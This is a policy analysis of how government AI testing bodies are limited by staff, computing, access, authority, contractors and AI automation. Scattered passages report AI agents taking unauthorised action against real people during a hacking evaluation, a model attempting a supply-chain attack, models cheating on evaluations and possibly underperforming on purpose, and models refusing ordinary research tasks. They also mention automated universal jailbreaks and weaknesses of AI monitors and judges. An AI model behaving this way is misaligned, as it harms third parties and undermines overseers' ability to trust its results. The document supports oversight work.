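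Computing comes to just under 7% of the budget in every version because IFP set it by formula. IFP consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing with that of similar bodies, but the 8% used in the formula is a planning assumption, not a record of actual spending. Citing the plan as evidence that testing bodies need eleven times as much money for staff as for computing would therefore be circular. IFP also gave every post the same salary, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers.

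For the $15 million that CAISI, the American unit, had for 2026, the formula gives 33 posts, which is within the estimate of 30 to 40 staff. Without the technology-fund loan, CAISI has $10 million, for which the formula gives 22 posts and about $680,000 for computing. The unit is therefore probably short of money for everything. That would explain why it lists no vacancies, since an agency held back only by a pay cap would have posts it could not fill.

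### What AISI spends

AISI's actual spending would be better evidence, but the British government does not publish it in enough detail. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a memorandum to Parliament, lists £69.0 million for the institute's research and development that year, £3 million more than the initial allocation. The memorandum does not split this sum between staff, computing and grants, and it describes the figures in the table where the sum appears as context, not a firm commitment.

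AISI's pay scale allows a rough estimate of its staff costs. If its roughly 250 staff earned £90,000 on average and cost 1.8 times their salary, the ratio IFP assumes for American staff, they would cost about £40 million. That would leave about £28 million, or 41% of the budget, for computing, contracts and grants to outside researchers, compared with 23% in IFP's plan. The real remainder may be larger, because policy and operations staff earn less than engineers. AISI could be spending several times as much on computing as IFP proposes, or it could be spending most of the remainder on grants.

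AISI's budget does not include all the computing it can use. AISI tells applicants that it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of national computing, through the UK's AI Research Resource and its programme for the largest supercomputers. AISI can use those machines to run models that anyone can download and to train small models for its own experiments. The models that matter most are the newest from OpenAI and Anthropic, and AISI cannot run them on those machines unless the companies hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise it has to rely on computers that the developer controls.

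### How costs grow with the length of the test

Developers charge for models by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Most tests limit how many tokens a model can use, and a model that reaches the limit fails. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI raised those limits and found that the usual ones considerably understate what models can do. Models solved about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. No model finished the 32-step network attack with a limit below 30 million.

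AISI's headline result is an estimate of the longest hacking tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For the strongest models, this was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. An agency that saves on computing could therefore underestimate both what models can do today and how quickly they are improving.

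The number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in proportion to the time it would take a human. AISI estimates that an hour-long task needs millions of tokens and a week-long task needs billions. AISI's evidence comes from hacking and software engineering, where an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit, so extra computing would not have helped.

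The table below converts these amounts into the cost of testing one model. It assumes a price of $2 per million tokens, ten attempts per task, and agents that use their whole limit. An evaluator's day costs about $1,600, based on $350,000 a year and 220 working days. The table also assumes that people read every transcript of the network attack and one in ten of the others, spending between one hour and two days on each, depending on its length.

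| Test | Token limit per attempt | Computing | Reading transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 short hacking tasks | 2.5 million | $3,900 | $16,000 |
| The same 78 tasks | 50 million | $78,000 | $62,000 |
| 32-step network attack | 100 million | $2,000 | $16,000 |
| 50 tasks that would take a person a week or more | 1 billion | $1 million | $160,000 |

Staff time costs more than computing in the first and third rows, and the two are close in the second. In the last row, computing costs six times as much as staff time. IFP's $5.7 million would pay for that test on five models and leave almost nothing for other tests. The figures leave out the cost of building the tasks, which is mostly staff time. A specialist who took six months to build a simulated network would cost $175,000, but the agency could then use the network to test many models.

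Prices differ widely, so the point where computing costs overtake staff costs could be much higher or lower. Hugging Face lists one Anthropic model at $15 per million tokens read and one Google model at $0.10. Developers also discount text that a model reads repeatedly, which makes up most of a long agent run.

Published tests of AI agents show costs rising. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long computer tasks, cost an average of $10.80 per task to run in July, when each attempt could last 90 minutes. In October, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the limit to three hours, stopping there "for cost reasons", and the average rose to about $48 per task. Much of the increase came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which cost about $30,600 for one pass through 77 tasks, or nearly $400 each. The other 14 models averaged about $23 per task.

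The three-hour limit probably affected some models more than others. Across all models, 21% of successes came in the last hour, so a longer limit would likely have produced more. But Astra solved 34 of its 36 tasks in the first hour, so more time would probably have added little to its score.

A government has to test whichever model is about to come out, at whatever price its developer charges, while a company can choose a cheaper model for its work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on AI research tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at an average of $89.90 per task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. A company might reasonably choose GPT-5.5.

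Hugging Face describes a project that spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine benchmarks once, and estimates that eight runs of each would cost $320,000. It argues that AI safety institutes, academics and journalists now run out of money before they run out of technical ability. That fits a university department or a newspaper, but $320,000 is less than the yearly cost of one American technical post and less than half of one per cent of AISI's budget. The claim would hold for a well-funded institute only if most of its tests resembled those in the last row of the table above.

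AI companies can also remove the cost of computing by giving testers free tokens. The non-profit METR has accepted free model access and credits from companies while refusing payment for its evaluations. No government testing body seems to have published what it pays for tokens in a pre-release test, though a company that wants the test has little reason to charge much. If tokens are free, the agency negotiates for computing as part of its access instead of buying it. The company then decides how many attempts the agency can make, and a small allowance would make the company's model look safer.

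### Secure computing

Some tests, such as examining a model's internal workings, require the model's weights and not just its answers. But a government that stores the weights of a frontier model becomes a target for foreign intelligence services.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged American unit, "CAISI+", with its own protected computers. The core of this system would have no connection to outside networks and would meet Security Level 5, the highest in RAND's scheme for protecting model weights. The federation also cites the consultancy Gladstone AI, which concluded that neither existing data centres nor the laboratories are secure enough to stop theft by a hostile state.

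The cluster could be small. The federation cites an estimate of 128 to 512 top-end chips, against the 16,000 that Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 model. At $2.50 per chip per hour, the rate Hugging Face uses, renting 128 to 512 chips for a year would cost $2.8 million to $11.2 million. The federation estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. Spread over five years, the set-up cost would be between a quarter and a third of total spending. Most of the set-up money would have to go on buildings, protection and other preparations, because the chips are cheap by comparison.

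The two American plans differ so much on computing because they are for different kinds of agency. IFP's 8% suits an agency that tests models on the developers' servers, while the federation's plan is for one that also holds the model weights. Money usually fixes a shortage of machines quickly, but secure computing takes longer. In the federation's timetable, construction would begin 12 to 18 months after the programme starts. Its estimate of chip numbers predates tests that use a billion tokens per attempt, so the cluster might need to be larger.

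A shortage of secure computers is probably not preventing these tests in the United States for now. No American law requires companies to hand over their model weights, so the government could finish a secure cluster and have no models to test on it. But it should start building before companies consent, because otherwise it will lose the first year or more of any access it gains. The federation suggests using classified computers at the Energy Department's laboratories in the meantime.

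### Short windows and restricted access

Elicitation proceeds in rounds, in which engineers run the model, read the transcripts to find out why it failed, improve its tools and run it again. If a round takes two working days, a window of ten working days allows five rounds. Extra computing lets the team make more attempts at once, but engineers must still read the transcripts before they can fix a problem. Extra staff help more, because they can divide the reading or try different set-ups in parallel.

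Agency staff cannot shorten the time a run spends waiting for the model to respond. Li and colleagues found that agents spent between 48% and 76% of a run waiting, and that the average step took 23 seconds with the fastest model and 141 seconds with the slowest. A developer could shorten the wait by giving the testers more capacity, which is another reason why computing for an unreleased model is a form of access.

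An agency can do much of the work before the testing window opens by building tests, practising on the developer's previous model and writing the analysis software. A team that has done this may need only a few days with the new model, whereas a team of new staff might need weeks. Testing time is therefore short partly because agencies lack prepared staff, and temporary appointments make that shortage worse.

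Access limited the test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in a different way. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their tests because of how the model was hosted, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, a week after the model's release. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so the testers probably had to send their tasks to computers that someone else ran. Governments would be reluctant to show their private hacking tests to a Chinese company. Kimi K3's overall score therefore rested on one public set of 41 tasks, and its margin of error was wider than for other models. More engineers or a larger computing budget would not have removed this limit.

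The institutes did run the 32-step network attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The same success rate over 100 attempts would narrow the range to about 5% to 18%, and the extra 90 attempts would cost at most $18,000 at $2 per million tokens. The strongest American models also had ten attempts each, so ten seems to be the institutes' standard practice and not a result of the short deadline. Buying more attempts looks like one of the cheapest ways to improve such a report, at least if software can do some of the extra reading.

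Testers also rely on developers to switch off safeguards in closed models. In the same assessment, the institutes tested the American models without their system-level safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Without the companies' help, the testers would have had to break the safeguards first or end up measuring how often the models refuse. The American unit expanded its voluntary agreements in May 2026, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, said they would help it "scale our work in the public interest", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer reported that the Commerce Department also removed a web page describing the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft that month, without explanation.

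An agency can run any test it likes on a model with public weights without asking anyone, and can rent 64 chips for two weeks for about $54,000 to do so. AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government with no access agreements could therefore learn roughly what the best closed models could do half a year before. That would help it prepare its defences, but would come too late to change how a company released its closed model.

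### Skilled staff without authority

The formula counts completed tests, but a completed test may have no effect. An agency's usefulness is closer to the number of tests multiplied by the share whose results reach someone who can act on them. If that share is near zero, doubling the staff achieves little.

The American unit came close to this position in 2026. Transformer described it as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington but only a peripheral part in the government's largest decisions on frontier models, such as imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delaying and then approving OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The unit seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company had to take it offline. By Transformer's account, the outcome depended more on a contest for influence among White House officials, the treasury secretary and business leaders.

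In June the administration also told the unit to stop publishing its assessments. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the pause would last while officials put the president's new order on frontier models into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Under that order, signed a week earlier, the NSA's director decides when to share the classified cyber assessments with developers and researchers.

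There is a case for secrecy, because a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into networks would also help attackers choose one, and intelligence agencies may use classified methods that they cannot describe. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted that the NSA's expertise was valuable but asked the White House to let the unit publish as much as possible, because open findings help other researchers build better tests and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026).

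The unit still publishes methods and some results on Chinese models, but its assessments of American models seem to have stopped. The Kimi K3 assessment came out six weeks after the halt, and NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which its Chinese developer released on 16 June. On 24 November the unit published draft guidance on uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. The administration's AI Action Plan told the unit to publish findings on Chinese censorship and propaganda where appropriate, but Khanna wrote in August that these had disappeared from its latest evaluations.

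The halt is the clearest case in which authority was the limit on public testing. The public lost most of what it could learn from the unit, although nothing suggests that the unit lost staff or computing that week. ABC News reported that by August Congress was asking why the reports had stopped, and that OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the unit more money and support. More money would let the unit run more tests but would not lift the order.

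AISI, like CAISI, lacks legal power, but it seems to have had more effect. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This is limited evidence about whether legal authority matters, because AISI is much larger and better funded, and some of the American findings may have gone only to classified readers. AISI does have close ties to people who can act. For example, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

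### Which input binds for which test

| Kind of test | Input most likely to bind |
|---|---|
| Question sets and short agent tasks | Skilled staff |
| Agent tests worth several hours of human work | Skilled staff, then computing for repeat runs |
| Agent tests worth a week or more of human work | Computing |
| Any test of a closed model before release | Access and time |
| Tests that need a closed model's weights | The developer's consent, then secure computing |
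| Tests of models that anyone can download | Skilled staff |
| Uplift studies with human participants | Staff time and participants |
| Results that outsiders can check | Authority to publish |

Question sets need so little computing because researchers have learned to shorten them. Hugging Face reports that one-hundredth of the computing can be enough to rank models in nearly the same order, while the best methods for agent tests reduce it only by a factor of two to three and a half. A shorter question set still needs subject experts to judge whether its questions measure anything that matters.

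Uplift studies use hardly any computing. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a model raises novices' success at a laboratory task from 20% to 40%. It needs about 80 people with the model and 80 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each works for two days, that is 320 days of participants' time, plus the time of the staff who recruit and supervise them. The tokens might cost a few hundred dollars. Such a study is also hard to fit into a ten-day window before release, however many evaluators the agency has.

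The same extra money would therefore buy different things in the three main agencies. By IFP's ratios, $1 million would give the American unit about two more posts and $68,000 of computing. That would be useful for a unit its size, though the public would see little of the result while the halt lasts. AISI can already afford very large token limits on its hardest tests, so it would probably gain more from a few engineers whom its pay scale cannot attract. The AI Office has the legal power to demand access to models, but any specialists it hired with new money would still have to accept the EU's fixed salary grades.

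## Using contractors and AI systems in place of in-house evaluators

Salary caps limit what an agency can pay its own staff, but not what it can pay a contractor. When a US agency reimburses a contractor's costs, federal rules let it cover more than $600,000 a year in pay for one person, over three times the cap for most federal employees. Agencies can therefore buy tests from people they could not afford to hire. They can also give part of the work to AI agents, which by late 2026 could do much of the engineering. Agencies still need a few in-house experts to decide what to test and whether to trust the results.

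### How governments buy tests

In an ordinary contract, the agency writes a specification, invites bids, picks a supplier and pays once it has accepted the work. The European Commission did this in 2025, inviting bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, mostly split by type of risk. The Commission's AI Office also receives technical assistance from METR, an American non-profit. The office can hire almost no non-EU citizens, but that rule does not cover an outside organisation's engineers.

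AISI has tended to use outsiders for smaller pieces of work. In November 2024 it offered a bounty for new evaluations and for the software that runs agents in them. Later it worked with the security company Irregular on how token budgets affect the results of hacking tests, and with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing transcripts. It gives away its main testing software and more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, switched from its own system to AISI's after a three-month trial. Shared software makes contracting safer, because an agency can rerun a supplier's test on its own machines.

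For DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published on 28 October 2026, CAISSI instead worked with the company under a cooperative research and development agreement. Such agreements let a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities to joint research but no money to its partner. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts compiled 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models.

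The questions are dual-use, meaning that the same answer could help someone make a useful material or a harmful one. Models answered about half of them correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Models often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even when they had recognised the possible misuse. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

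With 600 questions, the margin of error on a 67% score is only about four percentage points, far smaller than ten attempts at a network attack can give. But the score measures how well a model answers chemistry questions, while an official needs to know how much closer the model would bring a novice to making a weapon. Finding that out requires an uplift study with human participants, or at least a chemist who can identify which of the 600 questions cover steps where amateurs usually fail.

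The first benchmark took 20 months from the announcement of the partnership in February 2025. Scale says it could build similar benchmarks in any field the government cares about. The second should take less time, but no supplier could build a benchmark like this between a developer's announcement of a model and its release. Contracts, like IPA postings, suit tests that an agency can order a year ahead.

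### The intelligent customer

British nuclear regulators expect the operator of a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer", with enough expertise of its own to specify a contractor's work, supervise it and judge the result. An AI testing body needs the same ability.

Suppose an agency without an elicitation engineer orders a test of whether a new model can complete the 32-step network attack. The supplier runs ten attempts, each limited to 10 million tokens, and all of them fail. The supplier has fulfilled the contract and reported honestly. But AISI found that no model finished this attack with a limit below 30 million tokens, so the test could not have shown success. An experienced engineer would have specified a higher limit, or at least asked about the limit before accepting the report.

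The form of payment can affect how much work a supplier does on an evaluation. Under a fixed price, each extra round of improving the model's tools reduces the supplier's profit, so the supplier has a reason to stop early. If the agency reimburses costs, the supplier has a reason to keep going after the useful work is done. Only someone who knows how much effort a good test takes can tell whether the supplier did too little or too much.

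The number of experts an agency employs therefore limits how much contract testing it can oversee. If an in-house expert needs one day to specify and check five days of contract work, an expert who works 220 days a year can oversee 1,100 contract days, or five full-time contractors. An agency with no experts can still buy testing, but it has to take the supplier's word for the results. Even Scale accepts part of this. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

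Contractors also recruit from the same small pool. If a non-profit hires an engineer from AISI and AISI then contracts for that engineer's time, the government gains nothing and probably pays more. Contracting adds to the supply only when it brings in people the agency could not employ, such as foreign citizens, specialists who want to work part-time or people who will not move to Brussels. It can also let one team serve several governments. METR, for example, works with AISI, helps the AI Office and belongs to NIST's AI safety consortium.

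Some suppliers also work for the companies that governments test. METR has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, though it takes no payment for them. Commercial firms have more at stake financially. Signature Science, an American company, advertises chemical and biological testing of AI models through its national security business and offers it to "AI stakeholders", which could include developers. Scale has sold training data to several frontier laboratories, and in June 2025 Meta, which builds its own models, paid about $14 billion for 49% of the company. Nothing suggests that this affected DualChem. But Scale, now part-owned by one laboratory, holds a test that the government may use on all of them, and the test is useful only while its questions stay secret.

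American procurement rules already require agencies to check whether a contractor's other business could impair its objectivity. An agency could also make a contractor name its laboratory clients, or bar it from testing a client's model for a year. Strict terms would shrink an already short list of bidders, since the laboratories are the richest customers in this market. The government could also keep control of the test questions. In July 2026, NIST launched a platform that grades models on NIST's own data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

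### Writing and running tests with AI agents

The most detailed figures on what agents can do come from the laboratories' own research, which needs many of the same engineering skills as testing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often its coding agents finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

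| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | – | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise does not reliably measure how much agents have improved. The gap between the last two rows matters more for a testing body. Watching a long evaluation for crashes and stalls is similar to monitoring a training run. Building the software that connects a model to a simulated company network is closer to the last row, where agents fail three times in four. An agency could therefore have agents monitor its evaluations today, but it would still need engineers to build much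 of the software.

AI agents can write some kinds of test. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Marks, trentbrick and colleagues (2025) described three agents, one of which builds evaluations of a model's behaviour, and said they already used the agents to help audit Claude, Anthropic's model. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined the harder problem of evaluating agents, using 20 agents from 14 fields. It had no correct answers to check the automated evaluations against, so it compared them in pairs on qualities such as the relevance of their metrics and the quality of their code. These comparisons show which of two evaluations looks better made, but not whether either would catch the dangerous abilities a government would be paying to detect.

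Elicitation depends on choosing what to try next, and agents have improved fastest at this skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it separately from coding. The model under test read a research problem and proposed experiments, and a fixed coding agent carried them out. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end chip. The benchmark has eight AI research problems, and at least two human experts attempted each under the same rules. It measures how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the best expert on each task, an advantage of 2.3 times (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

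None of the eight problems was an evaluation of a dangerous ability, and all had a quick, reliable score. The result probably applies fairly well to elicitation, which also has such a score, since each task in a hacking test is either solved or not. It applies less well to work with a vague goal. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

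Some of the attack work in safeguard testing is now automated. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. These are prompts that get past a model's protections on almost any subject.

Running agents unattended also carries risks. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply chain attack. AISI has since tightened the security of its testing environment and says that work remains. Containing the tests may therefore require more engineers, even if an agency needs fewer to run them.

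### Reading transcripts and finding faults

Testing bodies have automated transcript reading more than any other part of their work. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, present an AISI tool that uses language models to label each phase of an agent's work, places the labels on a timeline and links each one to the passage it came from. They tried it on a single run in which an agent attempting a machine-learning research project made 554 tool calls, handed work to 79 sub-agents and produced almost 13 million tokens.

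Reading roughly 10 million words at 250 words a minute would take one person about 80 working days and cost around $130,000 at $1,600 a day. A model could read them once for about $26 at $2 per million tokens. Transect showed that the agent had spent most of its effort on operations and on producing the manuscript, and little on forming hypotheses, which nobody could have seen from the final score.

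The tool can collect labels from several models, or repeatedly from one, and report how often they agree. Another model can recheck uncertain labels and a random sample of the rest. Pilditch and colleagues point out that even when labels agree, only comparison with an expert's judgement can show that they are correct, and they leave the reviewer responsible for deciding what the evidence supports.

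In December 2025 CAISI, as the American unit was then called, described using AI tools to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations. It later contributed to a joint paper with AISI on the practice. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

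The same tools can find faults in the tests. A model may fail because a command crashed or because the scorer required a different answer format, and it may pass by guessing. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) scanned transcripts for these problems. Inspect Evals, the library of ready-made evaluations, has instructions for coding agents to review the code of every test and to check new ones before a person looks at them. AISI's July 2026 report of cheating in all of its hacking evaluations shows the need for such checks. Agents are good at finding crashes and guesses because these look much the same in every transcript. It is less clear that an agent would notice that a simulated network lacks the defences any real company would have.

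### Deciding what the results mean

The evidence for automation is weakest for interpreting results. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest human researchers measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. An evaluator with the same habit would report the difference between 3 and 4 successes in ten attempts as a finding.

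An AI evaluation's result can depend heavily on one scoring decision. METR estimated the length of the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and had to choose how to treat attempts it had flagged for suspect behaviour. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three robust. Software could produce all three estimates in minutes, but somebody still had to tell readers not to rely on any of them, and someone with the same expertise would be needed to check a contractor who delivered only one.

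Governments also need to know what a test score implies about real-world risk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that evaluators should ask how much risk a model adds to what an attacker could already do with existing tools. To answer that, they need to know who the attacker is and what currently stops them. This information is often classified and seldom written down in a form that an AI system could learn from.

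There is evidence that agents do worse when nobody can check the answer quickly. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study that gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, with thousands of dollars of computing, and found that they did much worse than on tasks with verifiable answers. Several stronger models have come out since the study appeared in July 2026, so its result is a better guide to which steps agents will take over last than to what they cannot do now.

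### What automation does to the shortage

If AI agents do the engineering, an agency needs fewer engineers, but it may not be able to run more tests. The hypothetical agency in the earlier example has 12 evaluators, and each test takes 120 evaluator-days. Suppose 40 of those days need senior judgement, which only four of the evaluators can supply, and the other eight do the engineering.

| | No agents | Agents do 90% of the engineering | Agents also halve the senior work |
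|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering days per test | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Senior days per test | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Tests the eight engineers allow | 22 | 220 | 220 |
| Tests the four senior evaluators allow | 22 | 22 | 44 |

In the second column, the agency still completes 22 tests because its four senior people were already fully busy, and it now has seven more engineers than it needs. In the third column, it has enough staff for 44 tests, but its $2 million computing budget covers only 25, before counting the computing the agents themselves use.

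Agencies could spend heavily on AI agents. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agents a day in October at list prices, one and a half times the daily cost of an American evaluator ($1,600). The top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. At the median rate, 100 technical staff at AISI would need about $53 million a year, or 60% of the institute's budget. Twenty people at CAISSI would need $10.6 million, more than Congress gave the whole unit for 2026. An agency would probably spend less than a laboratory that sells the tokens and is racing to build the next model, and TasteVal's $282 runs show that a well-defined job can be cheap. The money would still move from salaries to computing, which governments find easier to buy.

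Senior evaluators then become worth more. Cutting seven surplus engineering posts would free about $2.45 million a year at IFP's cost per post, enough to raise the pay of four senior people by several hundred thousand dollars each. American pay law forbids such raises for most staff, but NIST's 15 special posts, which looked too few for a unit of engineers, could be much more useful to an agency that needs only a handful of senior people. The agency would have fewer vacancies to fill, but it would compete directly with a laboratory for each one.

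Evaluators learn to recognise a bad test by building tests and reading transcripts, and agents are taking over that work. An agency that stops hiring junior engineers in 2027 may have nobody ready to replace its senior evaluators in 2031, unless it keeps some work for trainees that agents could do more cheaply. The laboratories also have an incentive to replace junior staff with agents, so the agency could not count on hiring people they had trained.

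### Testing companies with their own models

The best agents come from the companies that governments test, so an agency that automates its evaluations would depend on a tested company's product to judge that company. This has already happened outside government. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI developers on how much they disclose. Its researchers spend months gathering information by hand, so they tried an automated rater built on Claude 4, a model from Anthropic, which is one of the companies in the index. TasteVal used Anthropic models both to write the code and to look for cheating, and an Anthropic model came first. Its makers checked every flagged case by hand, but that check would miss any cheating the model failed to flag.

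Using AI systems as evaluators carries several risks. Language models tend to rate their own writing more highly than other people's, so a model acting as judge may be lenient with one from the same family. It may also share that model's blind spots, which is harder to detect. An agency that sends private test questions to a company's servers has to trust the company not to learn from them. The company's safeguards can also block legitimate work. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to work on one of TasteVal's eight tasks, which were ordinary AI research, and a team writing biological weapons tests can expect many more refusals unless it negotiates an exemption. Finally, an agency can lose access to a model, as a federal testing unit that relied on Claude could have in 2026 because of the administration's dispute with Anthropic.

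Using several vendors deals best with the last of these risks, and it helps with favouritism, because an agency can have one company's model judge another's. It improves accuracy less than it seems to if the judges miss the same cases. Suppose each judge misses 20% of cheating. If their mistakes were independent, two judges would both miss 4% and three would miss less than 1%. If half of the misses are cases that no current model can recognise, two judges still miss about 11%, and three or more miss about 10%. Companies may also object when a tester sends transcripts of their unreleased model to a competitor's servers.

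Open-weight models, which anyone can download, solve the secrecy and supply problems, since an agency can run them on its own computers and nobody can withdraw them. But the leading open models lag months behind the closed ones in quality. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) showed that an AI monitor's accuracy depends on how strong it is relative to the agent it watches, so an open-weight judge would be least reliable on the newest closed models, which governments most want to test. Agencies could sensibly use open models for routine checks and material that must stay secret, and closed models for the hardest transcripts, with the developers' consent.

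Human spot checks catch mistakes that all the models share, and a random sample puts an upper limit on how many faulty transcripts the judges missed. If experts read a random 100 of 1,000 transcripts that the judges passed as clean and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the transcripts, or 30, are faulty. At two hours each, the reading takes 25 working days and costs about $40,000. For very long runs, the experts can instead sample the judges' labels and follow Transect's links to the passages the labels are based on.

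An agency can also plant transcripts with known cheating among those the judges review and count how many they find. This takes less work than random reading and gives a separate score for each vendor's model, but it only measures kinds of cheating that somebody has already thought of. In either check, the reader must be able to spot what several strong models missed. That work requires senior staff, and in the example above their time would come out of the 20 days per test that the agents saved.
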